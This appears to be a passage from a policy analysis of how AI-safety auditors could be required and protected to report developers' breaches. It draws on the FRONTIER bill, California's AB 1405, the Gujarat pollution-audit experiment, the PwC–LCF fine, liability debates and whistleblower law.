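An Illinois official who doubted a redaction in an audit report would have to start an investigation or go to court to see the redacted text. The bill in the U.S. House provides a way to challenge redactions, but only for IVO assessments. The U.S. attorney general or a participating state attorney general who considers a redaction too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the original in private.

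The bill does not say what happens next. But the developer must publish a copy redacted according to the rules, so an overbroad redaction would apparently violate the publication requirement and expose the developer to the bill's daily penalties. An IVO cannot request a review, even though it wrote the report and knows what was redacted.

The compliance audit is more likely to report a broken commitment, but it has no such procedure. The Under Secretary may issue regulations on redactions for both reports, which could add one. The bill also exempts IVO reports from requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act but does not expressly exempt compliance audits. For those, the developer would have to rely on the act's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

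The bill's grounds for redaction include protecting a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Nearly every serious breach concerns such a mechanism, so a developer could try to redact the fact that a safeguard was missing by arguing that the sentence describes its safeguards. This would be harder in IVO assessments, where redactions must be "reasonably necessary", but the section on compliance audits lacks those words. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI prohibits redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but neither section of the bill does.

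The bill also leaves auditors exposed to lawsuits for breach of confidence. It gives licensed IVOs broad immunity from claims over harm caused by a catastrophe, but does not mention breach of confidence. An IVO sued over a compulsory report could argue that the law required it. An IVO that chose to refer a violation, as the bill permits, would have a weaker argument. Developers may impose confidentiality requirements on both IVOs and compliance auditors, but only those on IVOs must be narrowly tailored.

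### The clause that California removed

An early version of California's AB 1405 would have put a confidentiality rule for AI auditors into law. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of July 2025 describes it, an auditor could have disclosed a client's confidential information only with written authorisation or in one of seven cases:

- to comply with an enforceable subpoena or summons;
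- to defend itself in a case brought by the client;
- to answer an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator;
- to another auditor during a sale or merger of its practice, under a nondisclosure agreement;
- to another auditor for professional consultation;
- to a body that reviews professional standards or quality; or
- where state or federal law specifically permitted the disclosure.

Under this list, an auditor who found the five-week lapse could have answered a regulator's questions about it but could not have reported it without being asked. The last case would have mattered most for a future reporting duty, because if the legislature had later permitted or required auditors to report breaches, they could have done so without any change to AB 1405.

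The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, dropped both the prohibition and its exceptions, so an auditor's contract can now allow fewer disclosures than the exceptions did. For example, it could forbid the auditor to answer an informal inquiry from the attorney general's office, although a private contract cannot override a valid subpoena.

AB 1405 treats accountants differently by letting them meet several of its requirements by following their own professional rules, including the California Accountancy Act. That act has a list of exceptions very similar to the one the legislature removed, except that it allows disclosures the law specifically *requires*, not all those the law permits. If an accounting firm and an evaluation firm audited a developer together, a law that merely permitted reports might let the evaluators report but leave it unclear whether the accountants could.

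### A model clause

The following clause assumes that other provisions set the threshold, the recipients and the deadlines. The notes explain the choices.

> **1.** An auditor must make every report this Act requires. It may also give the authority any other information it reasonably believes is relevant to a suspected breach. No contract, professional rule or duty of confidence prevents it from doing either.

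The second sentence follows the British safe harbour and protects an auditor who is unsure whether a breach meets the threshold. The third is needed because contracts like OpenAI's may allow only disclosures that the law requires. It also resolves the confidentiality conflict for accountants.

> **2.** Neither an auditor nor anyone working for it is liable to any person for giving information to the authority under paragraph 1 in good faith, even if no breach occurred.

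This protection covers firms as well as individuals, and contract claims as well as trade secret claims. It does not cover a leak to a journalist or a competitor. An auditor who knowingly sent false information would not be acting in good faith.

> **3.** A contract term has no effect if it makes a report to the authority conditional on the developer's consent, advance notice to the developer, or the developer's confirmation of what an employee said.

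The paragraph would keep Apollo's attestation rule for publication but bar its use for confidential reports. The auditor should tell the authority which statements it has not confirmed. The developer would normally still receive its copy at the same time as the authority.

> **4.** A report must not include privileged legal advice, customer data that the authority does not need, or the name of an employee who spoke in confidence, unless that employee agrees or a court orders it. The auditor must still report any relevant fact that it knows from another source. It may send classified information only to an official cleared to receive it.

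If an auditor knows about a breach only from one employee whose role would identify them, it should describe the breach in general terms and ask the authority to demand the records, so that the evidence comes from the developer.

> **5.** A compulsory audit is not legal advice, whoever commissions it. A developer that shows a privileged document to its auditor or the authority keeps the privilege against everyone else.

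A state could apply this rule in its own courts, but federal courts normally use federal privilege law in cases about federal claims, so developers could rely on the rule everywhere only if Congress enacted it.

> **6.** The authority must keep a report secret until it publishes a version, and the report is exempt from public-records requests. The developer may propose redactions to protect trade secrets, security, customers or employees. It may not redact which commitment it broke, how long the breach lasted or whether it has repaired the breach, except while publishing that fact would help an attacker. The auditor may comment on any proposal. The authority must decide within 30 days, and the developer may ask a court to review the decision in private before publication.

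The developer may know best which details are sensitive, but it should not judge its own redactions. Letting the auditor comment corrects an omission in the FRONTIER bill, and court review protects the developer from an official who does not recognise a trade secret. In the case of the missing control on model weights, the public would eventually read that for two months one person could have copied the weights, and that the developer had restored the control. The name of the software and the update that disabled the control could stay secret.

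## Keeping auditors willing to report

Auditors who report a breach can lose income even if the law protects them from being sued. If the developer appoints the auditor, an auditor who reports honestly can lose next year's contract, while a reputation for leniency can bring in new clients. If the developer also negotiates the fee, it can choose whoever charges least, which often means checking less. The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

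### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and sends its report to the factory and the state's pollution board. The rules were strict on paper, since the board could ban auditors who filed false reports and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

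*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system barely worked in practice. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. Auditors in Gujarat sent their reports straight to the authority, as the FRONTIER bill would require of licensed assessors, but this had not kept them honest.

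The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half of them under the old system. For the rest, which they chose at random, they changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
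- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ordered back-checks at some of the factories under the old system, which let them check the accuracy of the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% just below it. In the back-checks, 59% were above the limit.

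Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that figure by about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the gap, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

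The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions in pollution. Duflo and colleagues link this to the pollution board saving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The board had cut off water or power to about 10% of the factories in the year before the study. An honest AI audit would have less effect in a state that can only fine the developer.

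Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient to the factories that choose them, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

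### How much of this the AI laws copy

Under the laws in Illinois and California, developers choose their own auditors, though California's experts have asked the state to consider assigning auditors instead. The table compares the experiment with the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives and includes a suggested design that follows the experiment more closely.

| Gujarat | FRONTIER bill | A closer copy for AI |
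|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer chooses | The authority draws from a list of qualified auditors |
| Flat fee from a central fund | The developer pays, but may not tie a compliance auditor's fee to the results | Developers pay into a fund, which pays a set fee |
| Random, unannounced back-checks | The Under Secretary may order a new assessment of a very large developer to validate earlier findings | A second auditor repeats a random fifth of the compliance tests |
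| Bonus for accuracy | None | The fund pays more to auditors whose findings match the back-checks |

The ban on tying fees to results would stop a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but not from hiring someone else next year. The bill also requires licensed assessors (IVOs) to show that they are independent of the AI industry, even though AI developers would be their paying clients.

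The power to order a new assessment is the bill's nearest equivalent to a back-check, but using it is optional, and the bill does not require a different IVO to do the work. This power also does not cover the compliance auditors, who are more likely to find broken promises.

Back-checks should be easier in AI than in Gujarat, at least for breaches that appear in records, because a preserved log stays the same while a factory's emissions can change in ten days. In the five-week case, a second auditor could compare the same deployment logs and monitoring records as the first. If an auditor hides one such lapse in each of five audits, and back-checkers independently re-examine a fifth of all commitments, the chance that they catch the auditor at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

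Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and some of those already work for developers on other projects. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. According to guidelines described by Jefferson Public Radio, evaluating AI models takes expertise in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, so an authority could draw only from auditors qualified for the particular job. If only two or three qualified, a random draw would still stop the developer from rewarding leniency, but it might often select the same auditor again.

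### PwC's silence about London Capital & Finance

Auditors are also more likely to report if they can be penalized for staying silent. In August 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined PwC £15 million for failing to report its suspicions about a client, London Capital & Finance. The FCA had never fined an audit firm before.

LCF sold high-risk bonds to the public and said it lent the money to other companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) sets out what PwC's auditors saw in 2016:

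- **8 September:** Payments from two of LCF's borrowers had come from the same bank account. LCF had not supplied basic documents such as its bank statements, and a senior person there was behaving aggressively.
- **13 September:** The auditors asked PwC's lawyers to check a draft email to LCF, because they worried that it might tip the company off.
- **14 September:** At a meeting, LCF denied knowing about certain directorships until the auditors produced evidence of them.
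- **20 September:** The auditors reported their suspicions to PwC's own money-laundering unit.
- **10 October:** PwC had satisfied itself that it could give LCF's accounts a clean opinion.

PwC did not tell the FCA at any point in these weeks. The FCA found that PwC suspected fraud by 8 September and should have reported it promptly, without waiting to confirm the suspicion. Auditing standards required PwC to report as soon as practicable, and without warning LCF's managers if their honesty was in doubt. The FCA did not decide whether PwC still suspected fraud in October, because PwC had to report its earlier suspicion either way.

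LCF collapsed in January 2019 after selling bonds with a face value of £237 million to 11,625 people. It had sold only about £10 million of them by April 2016. An early report might have spared many investors their losses, though the FCA did not hold PwC directly responsible for those losses.

The FCA called the failure negligent, not deliberate or reckless, and did not suggest in its notice that PwC kept quiet to keep the client. The auditors told PwC's risk managers, lawyers and money-laundering unit, but nobody told the regulator. A larger fine might not have prevented this. An AI statute could require each audit firm to name one person who must decide whether a suspicion has to be reported to the authority, and record the decision.

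The case against PwC relied heavily on the firm's own emails and internal reports. A firm that wrote less down would have been harder to punish, so a statute that penalises failure to report should also penalise missing records.

The size of the penalty matters too. PwC is Britain's largest audit firm by revenue, but a £15 million fine could close a small AI evaluator. The FCA can also disqualify an auditor or publicly criticise it. A regulator could fine AI auditors in proportion to their income and disqualify those that deliberately conceal a breach.

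### Strict and fault-based liability

A regulator's fine punishes an auditor for staying silent, whereas a lawsuit could make it pay for the harm that followed. Under *strict liability*, an auditor would pay if a client it had approved caused harm, even if its audit was careful. Under *fault-based liability*, it would pay only if it had been careless or worse.

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the debate over strict liability for financial gatekeepers. Supporters point out that injured outsiders have more reason to sue than the client, and that the auditor and client cannot sign away an outsider's claim. Under strict liability, courts also do not have to work out what a reasonable audit would have included. In theory, auditors would charge risky clients more, giving those clients a reason to behave better.

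Opponents of strict liability answer that auditors often cannot tell risky clients from safe ones, so they would charge every client for the average risk, and honest companies would pay for dishonest ones. Auditors might also demand wasteful precautions or be unable to get insurance. Neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard.

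The financial risk to auditors looks worse for AI. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the developer's model will cause $1 billion of harm. The auditor's expected liability equals its whole fee, leaving nothing to pay staff. An insurer would struggle to price a policy against this risk because nobody can estimate the probability with much confidence.

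Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI gatekeepers for several reasons. People in the field still disagree about what central terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" mean, and AI laws are vague and changing, so courts and insurers cannot easily predict which audits will prove wrong. New audit firms have no reputation to lose and may find it profitable to give clients overly favourable certificates. The public may read a certificate as approval of the whole product when the auditor has tested only one part of it. Under strict liability, such an auditor could be sued over risks it had no chance to examine, and Langenbucher expects auditors to respond with excessive monitoring.

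Her alternative is to regulate auditors in advance. They would publish their testing methods and give each client a short certificate or score. The state would accredit them and check their independence, as the EU does with notified bodies, and each client would have something like an audit committee to deal with its auditor.

Her argument is persuasive against making auditors pay for every harm a model causes, but much weaker against penalizing them for hiding a known breach. Even an auditor that cannot predict a catastrophe can decide whether to report that monitoring started five weeks late. Her short certificates would also be a poor substitute for breach reports, because an attorney general could not tell from a score which promise the developer had broken.

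Fault-based liability works only if the law specifies what auditors must do. Langenbucher describes the case of PIP, a French company that made breast implants from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality controls without making surprise inspections or checking its purchase records. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to do either. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. EU rules now require surprise inspections. An AI statute could avoid such a split by listing the records every auditor must check.

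### Immunity and revocation in the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill largely replaces lawsuits against IVOs with the threat of losing their licence. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives gives a licensed IVO immunity from claims for losses when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed becomes reality. The only exception is death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's rules is legally deemed not to have committed wilful misconduct.

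The exception does not cover property damage, so if an IVO deliberately hid a weakness and the model then caused $2 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the property owners could not sue the IVO. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly making material misstatements or omissions but sets no fine for doing so. Lying to a federal agency can still be a crime under other laws.

The main threat to an IVO is therefore losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, even if no catastrophe has occurred. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the model failed because the developer did not carry it out. The table applies this rule to five cases.

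| What happens before the model proves inadequate | Does the IVO keep its licence? |
|---|---|
| The IVO reports the weakness and recommends an adequate repair, but the developer refuses | Yes |
| The IVO reports the weakness, and the developer makes the recommended repair, which does not work | No |
| The IVO does careful work but misses a weakness that nobody had foreseen | No |
| The IVO knows about the weakness and leaves it out of its report | No, if the Under Secretary finds out that the model is inadequate |
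| The IVO lists 50 weaknesses and adequate repairs, and one of the 10 that the developer ignores causes the failure | Yes |

This rule is a form of strict liability, with the licence at stake instead of money. A careful IVO that misses an unforeseeable weakness gets the same penalty as one that conceals a known one. The rule also gives IVOs a reason to recommend more than a developer will accept, since an IVO can keep its licence if its recommendation is ignored but not if a repair fails.

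The immunity should make IVOs more willing to put their doubts in writing, because doing so would carry little legal risk. Without the immunity, a written warning could later serve as evidence in court that the IVO knew about a danger and did too little.

Who chooses the IVO largely determines whether the two provisions together produce candour or excessive warnings. Suppose a licence is worth $20 million in future income, and there is a 5% chance that an unreported weakness comes to light and the IVO loses its licence. Silence then has an expected cost of $1 million. Suppose also that the client is worth $4 million, and that reporting the weakness raises the chance of losing the client by 35 percentage points, roughly the gap that Dyck and colleagues found among financial auditors. Reporting then has an expected cost of $1.4 million, so the IVO has a financial reason to stay silent.

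If the authority assigned the IVO, the developer could not retaliate by switching, so the $1.4 million cost would disappear and the IVO would report the weakness. It would also report a weakness that, if unreported, had a 0.1% chance of losing it the licence, because the expected loss of $20,000 is far more than the cost of writing another paragraph. Bank reporting has the same problem of over-reporting when penalties are too high.

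As written, the bill would probably lead IVOs to say too little about weaknesses that embarrass a valued client and to warn too often about weaknesses the client would hardly mind hearing about. Assigning IVOs to developers would fix the first problem but worsen the second. Congress could limit the excess warnings by making revocation mandatory only for concealment or careless work, and by requiring IVOs to rank their findings. It could also withhold immunity from an IVO that knowingly left out a material weakness, including when the harm was to property.

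Compliance auditors would get neither the immunity nor the licence, so they could be sued over an audit and would have no federal licence to lose if they hid a breach.

### When a developer replaces its auditor

American public companies that change auditors must file a Form 8-K within four business days. They must disclose on the form whether the auditor resigned or they dismissed it, and any significant disagreements with the auditor from roughly the previous two years. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company must file that letter publicly.

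The FRONTIER bill does not require notice when a developer replaces its auditor. Under a rule like Form 8-K, a developer that dismissed the auditor in the five-week case would have to disclose their disagreement about the start of monitoring. If the developer called the change routine, the auditor could contradict it. The next auditor would also know which logs to check first. The notice should cover disputes over access as well as findings, because an auditor may leave before it has seen enough to prove a breach.

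Publicity does not stop a dismissal, however. American companies already had to disclose changes of auditor in the years Dyck and colleagues studied, and half of the auditors who exposed fraud still lost the client. An AI statute could go further by requiring fixed terms of, say, three years for auditors and the authority's consent to end a term early. A developer could still exclude the auditor from other paid work or answer questions slowly, so the auditor would also need a way to complain about access during the audit.

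### Protecting auditors' staff and sources

Suppose an analyst at an audit firm finds the five-week lapse, and the partner in charge leaves it out of the report to please the developer. If the analyst writes to the attorney general, the audit firm could fire the analyst, and the developer could ban them from its offices or ask the firm to take them off the audit.

SB 53 almost certainly does not protect this analyst, because its whistleblower rules, like those in Illinois, are written for the developer's own safety staff. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would probably stop the audit firm from punishing the analyst for reporting a suspected violation of law to the state. But it restricts employers, so it would not stop the developer from banning the analyst. The FRONTIER bill has no whistleblower protections.

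California's experts recommend extending SB 53's protections to contractors. This would protect an analyst at an audit firm only if the new wording covered contractors' employees as well as the firms themselves, and barred retaliation by both the developer and the audit firm. Congress left a similar question unclear when it protected whistleblowers after the Enron scandal. The Supreme Court settled it in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), ruling that the protection extended to employees of a public company's private contractors. An AI statute should cover contractors' employees explicitly.

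The developer's staff may need protection for talking to the auditor. Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that monitoring started five weeks late, and the developer then fires the engineer for mishandling sensitive information. The developer may have good grounds, if the engineer revealed secrets the auditor did not need, or it may be punishing ordinary cooperation. Outsiders would struggle to tell which. Either way, other employees would have reason to tell the auditor less than the rules allow.

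SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who talks to an outside auditor, because it covers only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. A statute could protect any employee who gives an appointed auditor information relevant to the audit through an approved channel. If the developer later disciplined that employee for mishandling information, it would have to prove that it would have done the same had the information gone to someone other than the auditor. Developers could still punish careless leaks, but engineers would not have to guess whether they could be fired for answering an auditor's question about the monitoring logs.
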